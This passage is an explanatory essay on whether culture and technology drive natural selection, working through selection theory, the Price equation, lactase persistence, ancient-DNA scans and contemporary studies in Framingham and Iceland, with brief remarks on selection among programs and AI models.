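# Whether culture and technology shape the natural selection of human and digital lineages

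## What natural selection requires and what the claim says

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because its members differ in ways that affect how many descendants they leave, and those descendants resemble them. Charles Darwin described it for plants and animals in 1859 without knowing about genes, and it does not depend on them. It can occur wherever there are lineages. A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants in which later members inherit traits from earlier ones, whether through genes, learning or copied files. Which lineages grow depends on the selective environment, which is everything outside a trait that determines how many descendants its bearers leave. This includes drought for a desert plant, and other people, laws, hospitals and contraceptives for a person.

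The claim is that culture and technology become part of the environment that drives natural selection, first of human genes and then of things that people or machines copy digitally: programs, AI models and, if anyone ever builds them, uploaded minds (computer emulations of particular people's brains). On this view, natural selection continues even though medicine keeps most children alive and couples use contraceptives to choose how many to have. The claim has four premises.

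1. Culture and technology affect who leaves descendants, and how many.
2. Some of the differences that matter here pass from parents to offspring.
3. The conditions that favour one inherited difference over another last long enough to change the population.
4. Digital copies can meet the same conditions: they vary, the variations affect how many further copies each one leaves, and those copies keep the variations.

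Premise 1 is the easiest to accept but establishes the least. Humans plainly change their surroundings and so change the selection they face, which biologists call niche construction. But premise 2 would fail if a vaccine changed which children survive without changing anything the survivors pass on. Premise 3 would fail if a law favoured one inherited temperament for thirty years and then lapsed. Premise 4 is somewhat independent of the others, because programs could undergo selection even if human evolution had stopped. None of the four premises implies that the resulting change is quick or welcome, or that it outweighs change from migration or chance.

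### Where the claim came from

The idea that machines evolve by a kind of selection is almost as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler had obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony, according to the history chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. He described the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and proposed that usefulness to people had played the role among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. This is closer to breeding than to selection in the wild, as Butler recognized. He wrote that machines depended on people for the continuance of their species until they grew reproductive organs of their own.

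In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins described selection more abstractly, as a competition among replicators, entities that make copies of themselves. He suggested that ideas and habits might be replicators, as well as genes. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that humans already rely on a growing store of information outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. He expected that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. He called this a genetic takeover.

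*The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), discusses both human and digital lineages. Bostrom observes that people today are out of equilibrium with their surroundings, since most have far fewer children than they could support. He thinks that if technology and social organisation stayed as they are, humans would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control. By supposing that they stay fixed, he assumes premise 3 for the human case. Uploads, he adds, could copy themselves almost instantly and skip childhood.

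### Lewontin's three conditions

To judge whether any of this counts as natural selection, one needs a definition that does not presuppose animals. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the one that most later writers start from:

- individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation);
- the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness);
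- parents and offspring are correlated in what they contribute to future generations (heritability).

Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance and said that it could be cultural. He also dropped the struggle over scarce resources that Darwin had taken from Malthus. His biological example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. The strains differ, the difference affects how fast they multiply, and daughter cells inherit it. After ten hours, the fast strain has doubled thirty times and the slow one twenty. If they started in equal numbers, the slow strain now makes up about 0.1% of the population, even though no cell has starved or harmed another.

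In this example, every cell leaves exactly two daughters, however fast it divides, so the strains are equally fit if fitness is the number of offspring per individual. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that several standard summaries, including Lewontin's own later ones, define fitness this way. Read strictly, they don't count this case as natural selection, because they rest on an unstated assumption that the whole population reproduces in step. For the simple case, he proposes comparing rates of growth per unit of time. This matters for any comparison of people with programs, because their generations can differ in length by a factor of thousands.

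Lewontin took an example of natural selection without organisms from experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues, who got RNA to multiply in a test tube. The tube held the four chemical building blocks of RNA, an enzyme that copies it, and one RNA molecule as the first template. Copying errors produced variants, which passed on their sequences. One variant resisted a chemical that hinders copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the resistant variant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute. Over 41 minutes with the chemical, the ratio of the variant to the ordinary RNA therefore rises by a factor of more than 1,400, while without the chemical it stays the same. Adding the chemical to the surroundings made an existing difference between the molecules affect how fast they reproduced. According to Premise 1, culture and technology have the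 same kind of effect.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of selection, because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation. If two viruses circulate and one spreads faster, Lewontin's conditions hold and its share rises. Selection stops once it has displaced the other, because every remaining copy is alike.

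### Selection without response, and change without selection

Selection and its result are separate things, and a population can have the first without the second. Take four plants, each of which will reproduce alone. Two are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each; two are 20 cm tall and leave three each. The average height is 15 cm. If one counts each plant once for every offspring it leaves, the average is 17.5 cm. The gap of 2.5 cm is the selection differential, S, and it measures how strongly reproduction leans toward the tall. The response, R, is the change this causes in the average of the next generation. Plant and animal breeders predict it with

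R = h²S

where h² is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is due to inherited differences. If h² is 0.4, the response is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 cm and the next generation averages 16 cm. If the tall plants were tall only because they stood in better soil, h² is zero. They still leave three times as many offspring, and the next generation averages 15 cm again. Heritability is also not a fixed property of the trait. A gardener who evened out the soil would raise the h² of height without altering a gene, because less of the remaining variation would come from the ground. Schools, diets and clinics can shift heritability in people in the same way.

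The breeder's equation assumes a tidy pattern of inheritance. George Price published a more general equation in 1970 that does without the assumption:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

The left side is the change in the average value of a trait z from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is the covariance of z and w, where w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The plants average two offspring, so w is 0.5 for the short ones and 1.5 for the tall. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages, or 17.5 − (1 × 15) = 2.5 cm, which is the selection differential again. The second term is the average difference between offspring and their own parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. Suppose the offspring of short plants are as tall as their parents, while the offspring of tall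 plants are 1 cm shorter than theirs. Tall plants produce six of the eight offspring, so the second term is −1 × 6/8 = −0.75 cm. The total change is 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75 cm. Averaging the offspring directly gives the same result, since two at 10 cm and six at 19 cm average 16.75 cm, which is 1.75 cm above the parents' average of 15 cm.

The full equation reduces to the breeder's equation when offspring fall back toward the population average by a fixed proportion. If h² is 0.4, the offspring of tall plants average 17 cm, 3 cm less than their parents, and those of short plants average 13 cm, 3 cm more than theirs. The second term is then (−3 × 6/8) + (3 × 2/8) = −1.5 cm. Adding it to the first term gives the same 1 cm response as before.

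Price's second term can also cancel the first. If the tall plants' offspring had been 3⅓ cm shorter than their parents, the average would have stayed at 15 cm. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. In a population of twelve, the richer have more offspring and wealth has a heritability of 0.74, yet the next generation is no richer, because offspring tend to end up poorer than their parents. So a population can meet Lewontin's conditions without changing. This matters for culture and software, where what passes to the next generation may change systematically during transmission.

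Neither equation shows why some individuals had more offspring. If a cow happened to trample the short plants, the covariance would still be 2.5. Biologists call change from such accidents drift, and it is strongest in small populations, where a few accidents have a larger effect. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes selection from drift by requiring that differences in a trait be partly responsible for the differences in reproduction. The same rule excludes traits that are merely correlated with the trait under selection. If tall plants also have deep roots, and the roots save them in a drought, average height rises without selection on height.

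The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed comparing each individual's actual number of offspring with the number expected for its kind, and counting the difference as drift. Godfrey-Smith replies that an accident can also produce exactly the expected number, so a match doesn't show what caused it. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* raises a deeper doubt. Events that biologists call accidental also have ordinary physical causes, and the distinction between selection and drift may come down to how much pattern there is in who does well. That distinction is enough for practical purposes. If tall plants do better because of their height, they should also do better in the next field, but there is no reason to expect this if they did better because of a wandering cow.

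### How long a small advantage takes

The chapter also gives the simplest model of selection, from which one can work out its speed. A large population contains two types, A and B. Every individual reproduces alone, at the same moment, and its offspring are exact copies. If A makes up a share p of the population, and the types leave W_A and W_B offspring on average, A's share in the next generation is

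p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

B's share, 1 − p′, has (1 − p)W_B on top and the same denominator. Dividing the first by the second removes the denominator:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (W_A / W_B)

The odds of type A are p/(1 − p). If A has a proportional advantage per generation of s, called the selection coefficient, then W_A/W_B equals 1 + s. The odds of A therefore multiply by (1 + s) every generation, and by (1 + s)ᵗ after t generations.

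Now let s be 0.01, so that A leaves 101 offspring for every 100 that B leaves. For A's share to rise from 1% to 99%, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 = 9.190 / 0.00995, or about 924 generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 23,000 years, which is longer than people have farmed. In ten generations, or 250 years, A's share would rise from 1% to 1.1%, a change that few surveys could detect. A program that copied itself once an hour would complete 924 generations in 39 days.

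The number of generations depends heavily on s. The same change in frequency takes about 97 generations when s is 0.1 and about 9,200 when s is 0.001. Some advantages are much larger. In *Oenothera*, the evening primrose, Lewontin reports a type of pollen with an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over its rival, enough to cut the rival's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations if nothing opposed it.

All of this assumes that s is constant, which is why premise 3 is needed. Suppose a custom gives a type an advantage of 0.01 for 100 generations, raising its share from 1% to about 2.7%. If the custom then reverses and the type has a disadvantage of 0.01 for the next 100 generations, its share returns to almost exactly 1%, even though selection acted in all 200 generations.

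### More and less Darwinian populations

Lewontin's conditions suggest a yes-or-no answer, but neither answer fits cases like the computer virus well. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed placing populations in a space with several dimensions, where some populations lie close to the textbook cases of evolution and others lie far from them. Cailin O'Connor (2012) describes these dimensions in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Three of them bear most directly on culture and software.

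Fidelity of inheritance is how closely offspring match their parents. When it is too low, each generation loses the adaptations that selection has accumulated, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Abundance of variation is the supply of differences for selection to act on, which most computer viruses lack. The third dimension is how far reproductive success depends on an individual's intrinsic traits, such as limb length, rather than on outside events, such as a lightning strike. The cells of an animal's body score low on this dimension because, although they multiply and differ, whether a cell leaves descendants depends largely on its place in the body. Godfrey-Smith holds that when larger units evolve, their parts can lose their Darwinian character in this way.

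Godfrey-Smith lists two more dimensions: how much members of the population compete with one another, and how smoothly fitness varies with traits, so that a small change in traits brings a small change in fitness. He calls the list incomplete. For AI systems, Boudry and Friederich add how far traits spread sideways between lineages and how far intelligent designers direct the new variants. Selection can still act on directed variants, since Godfrey-Smith's account does not require variation to be random, though selection may then explain less of the outcome.

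O'Connor doubts that one can locate a population in this space. Small changes in a trait might have moderately small effects everywhere in one population, while in another half the possible changes have no effect and the other half have drastic ones. The two could get the same average smoothness score but would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith responds to worries about measurement by using "high" and "low" instead of numbers and calling the space a heuristic. O'Connor replies that coarser scores do not help here, since neither population is clearly smoother, but she still finds the space useful for seeing why some populations evolve by selection and others hardly do. Used that way, it turns premise 4 into a question of degree. A set of programs might satisfy Lewontin's three conditions and still have so little variation, or depend so much on the decisions of the people who run them,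 that selection among them would produce very little.

### Fitness is not merit

In the equations of natural selection, fitness is the expected number of descendants of a type, usually stated relative to other types. An organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected number of five, whatever its other qualities. The word also has other meanings. Herbert Spencer, who brought it into evolutionary theory in 1864, meant an organism's fit with its surroundings, and everyday speech adds health and vigour.

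Fitness in the sense of reproductive success does not require being admirable or beneficial. Bostrom notes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks, which few people would call the mark of an admirable life. Lewontin describes a mutant of the bread mould *Neurospora* in which abnormal versions of the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, replace the normal ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. The abnormal mitochondria are fitter within the cell, but the mould does not benefit.

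Selection also doesn't guarantee that average fitness rises. Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that it does as long as there is no mutation. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this result by substituting fitness for z in the Price equation. The first term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average, which is never negative. For the four plants it is 1/2, so if offspring inherited their parents' fertility exactly, the average would rise from 2 offspring to 2.5. The second term can be negative, because in living things most mutations that affect fitness lower it. Harris shows that a less fit type whose descendants stay about as fit when they mutate can then displace a fitter type whose descendants soon lose their advantage through mutation.

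## How culture changes the selection of human genes

Biologists who study how culture affects genes define culture broadly, as the information that people acquire from one another by teaching, imitation and other kinds of social learning. A recipe is culture on this definition, and so are a marriage rule and the knowledge of how to milk a goat. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, argue that culture has often led the way in human genetic change. The process takes four steps:

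1. A practice spreads through a population by learning.
2. The practice changes what people eat, which diseases they meet or whom they have children with.
3. Under the new conditions, carriers of some gene variant leave more descendants than other people do.
4. The conditions last for enough generations to shift the variant's frequency.

A cultural change can spread within a generation because people copy neighbours and strangers as well as their parents. Richerson and colleagues report that when sweet potatoes that tolerate cool weather reached the highlands of New Guinea a few centuries ago, they caused rapid population growth and social change. In that time, which is ten or twenty human generations, a gene variant with a 1% advantage would barely have become more common.

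A practice can also prevent the third step. Warm clothing, for example, shields people from selection for cold-resistant bodies. Richerson and colleagues think that flexible behaviour shields genes from selection when conditions are close to those a population is adapted to. When conditions differ more, it increases selection, because it lets people survive in places that don't suit their bodies. The people who left tropical Africa for northern Eurasia presumably relied on clothing, shelter and fire at first, and later evolved stockier bodies and lighter skin. So the existence of a technology doesn't show whether selection on a related trait has strengthened or weakened.

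In gene–culture coevolution, learned practices alter selection on genes, and genes in turn affect what people learn. Many researchers use the term even when they can show only that learned practices altered selection. *Not by selection alone* (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this looser use with a stricter one from ecology, which requires each side to change in response to the other.

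### Niche construction and the extended phenotype

The second and third steps together are a case of niche construction. A beaver that dams a stream creates a pond, and natural selection favors later beavers suited to living in it. When people make such changes through learned practices, biologists call it cultural niche construction.

Richard Dawkins had described beaver dams differently in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is its body and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. Dawkins argued that a gene's effects extend beyond the body, so a dam is as much an effect of beaver genes as a beaver's teeth are. On this view, selection favours a gene for better dams because the dams help the beavers that carry it. This explanation holds only if differences between dams result from differences between the builders' genes.

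Niche construction is a broader idea because it doesn't require the builder's behavior to have a genetic cause. A beaver pond alters selection on every beaver born beside it, and on the fish and plants too, whatever led the beaver to build the dam. Most human cases fit only this broader idea. Children learn dairying from other people, for example, and a family that took it up for no genetic reason would still put its descendants under selection for digesting milk.

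### Lactase persistence

The best-known human case involves lactase, the enzyme that splits lactose, the main sugar in milk, into two smaller sugars that the small intestine can absorb. About 65% of people make 90–95% less lactase after weaning, according to *The Importance of Lactose in the Human Diet*. If they drink milk, the lactose passes undigested into the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing cramps, bloating and diarrhoea. The other third or so of people keep making lactase as adults, a trait biologists call lactase persistence.

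In Europe, lactase persistence usually comes from a change of one DNA letter, from C to T, about 14,000 letters away from the lactase gene. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* explains that the T version stops the body from turning the gene down after weaning, and that one copy is enough. The same stretch of DNA contains four other variants associated with lactase persistence in Arab and African populations. Separate mutations with the same effect became common among peoples who kept dairy animals, which is good evidence that milk drinking helped them spread. A single variant might spread because its first carriers happened to belong to a growing population, but that would not explain why this happened several times. The anthropologist Hawks writes in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that there has been no selection for lactase persistence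 where dairy animals were unimportant to diet.

The order of events also fits. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) notes that the T variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe and would probably have given no advantage without a supply of fresh milk. People therefore took up dairying before they could digest milk well as adults.

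*The Importance of Lactose* gives a second-hand estimate that the trait raised survival to reproductive age by 5–10% per generation. Read as a selection coefficient s, that is 0.05 to 0.10. In Germany and Austria, 71–80% of people now carry at least one copy of T. If 75% do, the other 25% have two copies of C. With random mating, C's share of all copies is the square root of 0.25, or 50%, so T's share is also 50%.

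Suppose T started at 1%. Its odds then had to rise from 1/99 to 1, a factor of 99. Under the odds rule, which multiplies the odds by 1 + s each generation, this takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations, if s is 0.05. But the rule assumes that every T copy does better than every C copy by the same proportion, and dominance breaks this assumption. Because one T is enough, a C copy paired with a T benefits just as much as its partner does. If T's share is p, a C copy has a T partner with probability p, so its average success is 1 + ps, while that of a T copy is 1 + s. T's odds therefore multiply each generation by

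(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

This is almost 1 + s when T is rare, but only 1.005 when T reaches 90% and s is 0.05, because most of the remaining C copies are then in people who digest milk well.

| Advantage s | 1% to 50%, odds rule | 1% to 50%, T dominant | 50% to 99%, T dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94 generations | 115 generations | about 2,150 generations |
| 0.10 | 48 generations | 59 generations | about 1,120 generations |

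Dominance adds only about a fifth to the time T takes to become common, but it makes C very hard to eliminate. Many people are therefore likely to remain unable to digest lactose even after a long period of strong selection.

The dates allow a rough check on these coefficients. *The Importance of Lactose* places the trait's origin between 4,000 and 7,500 years ago, which is 160 to 300 generations at 25 years each. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, infer that selection was strong until about 100 generations ago and then declined. If most of the variant's rise happened before that decline, it took 60 to 200 generations. A dominant variant needs an s of about 0.10 to go from 1% to 50% in 60 generations, or about 0.03 to do so in 200. A starting share below 1% would require a higher s. The often-quoted 5–10% is therefore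 possible, but it depends on the trait having originated late in this range.

It is harder to explain why the variant was so useful, because people can get much of the benefit of milk without it. Cheese-making removes lactose, and *Detection of dairy products from multiple taxa in Late Neolithic pottery* cites evidence that people who probably lacked lactase persistence ate dairy foods. Some populations without the known variants tolerate milk, and *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* suggests that their gut bacteria may be the reason. If dairying alone drove the selection, the variant should have spread fastest where people used the most milk, but the archaeological record doesn't show this.

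Richard Evershed and colleagues, in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), argue that famine and disease, as well as milk use, help explain the spread of the lactase persistence variant. A healthy adult without the variant could drink milk with some discomfort, but the resulting diarrhoea might be fatal for someone already weak from hunger or infection. They found that indirect signs of famine and disease predicted the variant's rise better than the amount of milk people used. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, point to a steadier benefit, since milk supplies calories and protein and seems to be associated with greater growth.

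In Evershed's explanation, selection still requires dairying, but its strength also depends on something else. This may help explain the decline in selection that Colbran and colleagues infer. Europeans did not give up milk 2,500 years ago, so selection can fade while the practice behind it continues. A long-lived custom is therefore not enough to satisfy premise 3 of the claim, that the conditions favouring a difference last long enough.

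### Starch, malaria and alcohol

The evidence is weaker for other candidate cases, such as the gene for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch. People differ in how many copies of this gene they carry, and Richerson and colleagues list extra copies among the adaptations to farmers' starchy diets. According to Kasser and colleagues, two ancient-DNA studies from 2024 suggest that copy number may have risen after people adopted agriculture. Starch is a plausible cause because amylase digests it, but the timing of the rise does not prove that starch caused it.

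For malaria, the biological advantage is clearer than the role of culture. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a severe blood disease. Selection therefore holds the variant at an intermediate frequency instead of carrying it to 99%. If people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 1 − a and people with two 1 − b, the variant settles at a share of

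a / (a + b)

If malaria reduces the number of offspring of people without the variant by 10%, and people with two copies have none, the variant's share settles at 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Without malaria, this reduction is zero and the variant tends to disappear. Richerson and colleagues attribute the spread of such variants to epidemic diseases that came with the growth of farming populations. If that is right, farming changed selection indirectly, through a parasite, and the parasite could sustain that selection even if people forgot how the disease had arrived.

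*ADH1B*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, provides better evidence on timing. Colbran and colleagues find that selection for a variant linked to poor alcohol metabolism increased distinctly in East Asia between 100 and 150 generations ago. Some researchers connect this increase with rice farming, which made alcohol easier to produce. The gene also shows selection in Europe, but the East Asian variant is rare there, and nobody knows whether selection acted on the same trait. Selection favoured the same version of *FADS1*, a gene involved in making certain fatty acids, in both regions, with a selection coefficient of about 1% in Europe. Researchers generally explain this as an adaptation to farmers' plant-heavy diets.

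A pattern found in distant populations is less likely to be an accident of local history, though the same pattern doesn't always appear. In *Quantifying gene-culture coevolution*, Kasser (2025) looked for recent selection in the genomes of present-day Hawaiians and found it mostly in immune genes, with little evidence of culturally driven adaptation to diet. But a comparison of 24 Pacific populations in the same thesis found that variants in metabolic pathways correlated with the balance between food from the sea and from the land.

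### What ancient DNA adds

Researchers studied lactase because they already knew that some peoples drink milk. A genome-wide scan avoids this bias by testing millions of variants without choosing a candidate first. The largest so far, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), compared DNA from 6,438 living people with DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years.

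Migration is the main difficulty. If brown-eyed families move into a region, brown eyes become more common there even if they bring no advantage. The team therefore measured how closely each person was related to every other, and used this to predict the frequency of each variant. They then tested whether knowing when each person lived improved the prediction. They counted a variant as selected if its frequency kept moving in one direction, across times and places, by more than ancestry could explain.

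By this test, 479 places in the genome have a better than 99% probability of selection. No earlier scan of ancient DNA from the region had found more than 21. The median selection coefficient is 0.86%, but the team defines the coefficient slightly differently from the s in the odds rule. In the team's equation, it is the change in the logarithm of a variant's odds every two generations, with a generation of 29 years. The odds of a typical selected variant therefore multiply by about 4.4 over 10,000 years, which would raise its frequency from 5% to 19%.

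The scan finds selection but does not identify its cause. Its timing is part of the evidence that culture played a role. Selection on traits of the immune system, heart and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, and Akbari and colleagues suggest new diets, larger populations and life close to domestic animals as reasons. Brouillette (2026) reports in *Humans Haven't Stopped Evolving* that selection was more intense in the last 5,000 years than in the 5,000 years before that.

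Timing also counts against some familiar explanations. A variant that gives people with two copies a 19-fold higher risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, rose in frequency from about 0% to 20% within the last 4,000 years. If avoiding illness from wheat had been the main pressure, the variant should have become rarer. The team suspects that a pathogen caused the increase, and thinks that exposure to it did not come mainly from the rise of farming. Another variant, which protects against HIV, had already become more common between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, so the medieval Black Death cannot have caused that increase, although one earlier study proposed that it did. The team found no directional selection on the main cystic fibrosis variant, which many geneticists thought had spread because it protected carriers from cholera.

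Specialists still disagree about how many of the signals are real. Colbran and colleagues used a different method on 7,244 people from five parts of the world and found 31 signals, 24 of them in Europe. They attribute most of the difference between European scans to the threshold for counting a signal. Akbari's raw test scores are inflated, and the usual correction would divide them by about 2.18, which puts the threshold at a raw score of 11.9. Akbari and colleagues divide by 1.51 instead, which puts it at 8.23. They argue that the usual correction wrongly assumes most of the genome is free of selection, when most of it lies near variants that selection has affected. In support, they show that variants with higher scores are more likely to affect a known trait in living people, and that this likelihood stops rising at about 8.23. In their simulations, this pattern appears only when directional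 selection is included.

Colbran and colleagues accept that many variants with coefficients below 1% were probably under selection, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how accurately a scan can identify them. Earlier scans give some reason for caution. They found 38 signals outside the main immune region that passed the formal threshold, and 20 of these failed to replicate in Akbari's data, mostly because the earlier scans had not fully allowed for population mixture.

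Hawks points out that the test assumes a constant coefficient, so it will tend to miss variants whose advantage changed. One tuberculosis risk variant rose from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, with a coefficient of 2.3%, and then fell to about 3%, with a coefficient of −1.9%. Cases like this suggest that the scan misses some selection and that premise 3 often fails over several thousand years. Akbari and colleagues also conclude that coefficients must have changed. If hundreds of variants had kept advantages of this size for tens of thousands of years, populations would now differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do at only a handful.

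The most controversial results concern polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants on a trait, as measured in living people. Over ten millennia, the average score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation, while the scores for intelligence tests and years of schooling rose by 0.74 and 0.63 standard deviations. Nobody went to school for most of that time, so selection cannot have acted on schooling itself. Many of the variants that raise the schooling score also lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, and selection may have favoured them for that or some other reason. Hawks adds that a score from one population may predict poorly in another, because neighbouring variants are inherited together in different combinations. Akbari and colleagues repeated the schooling test with effects measured in East Asians and found the same trend. This makes an error from European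 population history unlikely, but it does not show which trait was useful in the Bronze Age.

### Culture and selection in other animals

Learned behaviour may have altered genes in other species too. Whitehead, Laland and colleagues (2019), in *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, consider killer whales the most compelling case. Some groups of killer whales eat fish and others eat mammals, and young whales learn these diets from their elders. The groups also differ in genes for digestion, and these differences look adaptive and show signs of recent selection. Mammal-eating whales in the North Pacific and the Antarctic have changes in the same set of genes but at different positions, much as Europeans and Africans have different lactase variants.

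British great tits have undergone selection on genes for beak shape, and birds that use garden feeders have larger beaks. In experiments, great tits learned from one another how to get food from feeders, so social learning probably spread the habit and changed selection on beaks. Other explanations remain possible for both the tits and the whales. A variant can become common by chance when a small population expands, and the whale studies have not yet ruled this out.

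### Narrow and broad definitions

Some researchers see a gap between the theory and its evidence because so few cases are beyond dispute. Whitehead and colleagues mention more than 100 human variants, besides the familiar ones, for which researchers think cultural practices were the main source of selection, but they say this can't be certain because the cause is hard to prove. Researchers can't observe how the same populations would have evolved without a given practice, such as keeping cattle in the Neolithic.

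Kasser and colleagues reply that the field has defined its subject too narrowly, since what they call narrow gene–culture coevolution covers only selection. Their broad version also includes culture's effects on migration and drift. They cite Simon and Coop (2024), who compared European DNA from about 5,000 years ago with that of living people. Simon and Coop attribute nearly all the change in variant frequencies to drift and to gene flow (the arrival of genes with migrants), especially from the Yamnaya, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Culture could have contributed to this gene flow, since wagons and horse-riding may have made the Yamnaya expansion possible. Kasser also finds that warfare seems to have reduced gene flow between Pacific islands in the centuries before European contact.

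Akbari's figures fit this picture better than the number of selected variants suggests. The team estimates that directional selection accounts for only about 2% of the change in variant frequencies, so hundreds or thousands of variants can be under selection even though most of that change has other causes.

The broad definition covers more of the ways culture affects human genes, but it does not provide the missing evidence for selection. If riders carry their genes across a continent and the variants do not affect how many children people have, culture has changed the population without natural selection. In practice, migration and selection are hard to separate. Hawks points out that people with dairy animals had more descendants at some times and places partly because some of them carried lactase variants. As their numbers grew, they spread. A statistical model that counts this spread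 as migration will leave out the selection that helped cause it.

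## Whether selection continues in technological societies

Most of the selection described so far acted on populations in which many people died before they could have children. Stephen Stearns, a biologist at Yale, thinks natural selection continues in rich countries, although many people believe medicine and contraception have ended it. In *We're not there yet*, published in Yale Alumni Magazine, he accepts that medicine has transformed survival but points out that selection depends on reproductive success, of which survival is only a part.

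Biologists measure the room for selection by the variance in relative fitness, which they call the opportunity for selection. *Natural and sexual selection in a monogamous historical human population* divides it into components, one of which comes from differences in survival. If four of ten newborns die in childhood and the other six have equal numbers of children, the opportunity for selection is 0.67, all of it due to deaths. If all ten survive, but two have no children, two have one, four have two and two have four, the opportunity is still 0.54. This is only an upper limit on selection, because if family size depended entirely on luck, the variance would be just as large and nothing would evolve.

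Real populations differ in the same way. Asia Research News' *Human evolution*, which summarises a review by Stearns and others, reports that fertility varies more among people in developed countries, while mortality contributes more to fitness in developing countries.

Industrialisation also changed who has larger families. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 wills left by English men between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries. The wealthiest of these men had nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. Around the world, the link between income and reproductive success generally turned from positive to negative after the Industrial Revolution. If any inherited differences affect income, variants that selection favoured in 1700 may now be at a disadvantage.

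### Framingham

The best-known measurements come from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed the health of residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. In *Natural selection in a contemporary human population*, Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2010) used its records to estimate selection on 2,238 women who had passed menopause and so had completed their families. They tested whether traits such as blood pressure and height were associated with the number of live births, after largely removing the effects of education, smoking and contraception. Since genes that affect one trait often affect another, they estimated selection on several traits together. They then combined these estimates with the traits' heritabilities to predict how the traits would evolve.

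Coyne (2009), in *Are humans still evolving?*, a summary that Stearns checked, gives the predictions for ten generations, or roughly 300 years:

| Trait | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Total cholesterol | −3.6% (from 224 to 216 mg per 100 ml) |
| Systolic blood pressure | −1.9% |
| Height | −1.3% (2.1 cm) |
| Weight | +1.4% |
| Age at first birth | −1.7% (from 26.18 to 25.74 years) |
| Age at menopause | +1.6% (0.8 years) |

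Other causes can easily hide changes this small. The average height of Japanese people rose by more than 11 cm after 1900, which *Are we still evolving?* (2010) attributes to better nutrition and medical care. That is about five times the loss predicted for Framingham women, in about a third of the time and in the opposite direction. One of the researchers told Time that a new school-lunch programme could wipe out the predicted changes. The prediction is therefore only that the women's descendants should be about 2 cm shorter than they would have been without selection.

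The heritability estimates are weaker evidence. A daughter may resemble her mother in weight because they ate the same food, and Byars and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not separate genes from culture. *Genetic links between post-reproductive lifespan and family size in Framingham* adjusted for smoking, education, country of origin and maternal effects, and still found a heritability of 0.44 for women's age at menopause and 0.18 for their age at first birth. The heritability of number of children was only 0.09 in women and was indistinguishable from zero in men.

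According to *The Biodemography of Fertility*, Milot and colleagues found that women's age at first birth in a historical Canadian population fell by about three years over 140 years, and attributed the fall to natural selection. The fall was about fifteen times faster than the one predicted for Framingham. The population consistently had large families by custom, so it came unusually close to meeting premise 3, that the conditions favouring a difference persist.

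### Iceland

DNA avoids part of the problem with family resemblance, because diet and schooling don't change a person's genetic variants. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a polygenic score for education, using effects measured in 278,948 people outside the Icelandic samples. The score explained 3.74% of the variation in Icelanders' education. They then compared the scores of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 with a nearly complete national genealogy.

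For each additional standard deviation of the score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer. Women who became mothers also had their first child 0.59 years later. Early births account for the difference in family size, since the score has no correlation with the number of children women had at 22 or older or men had at 23 or older.

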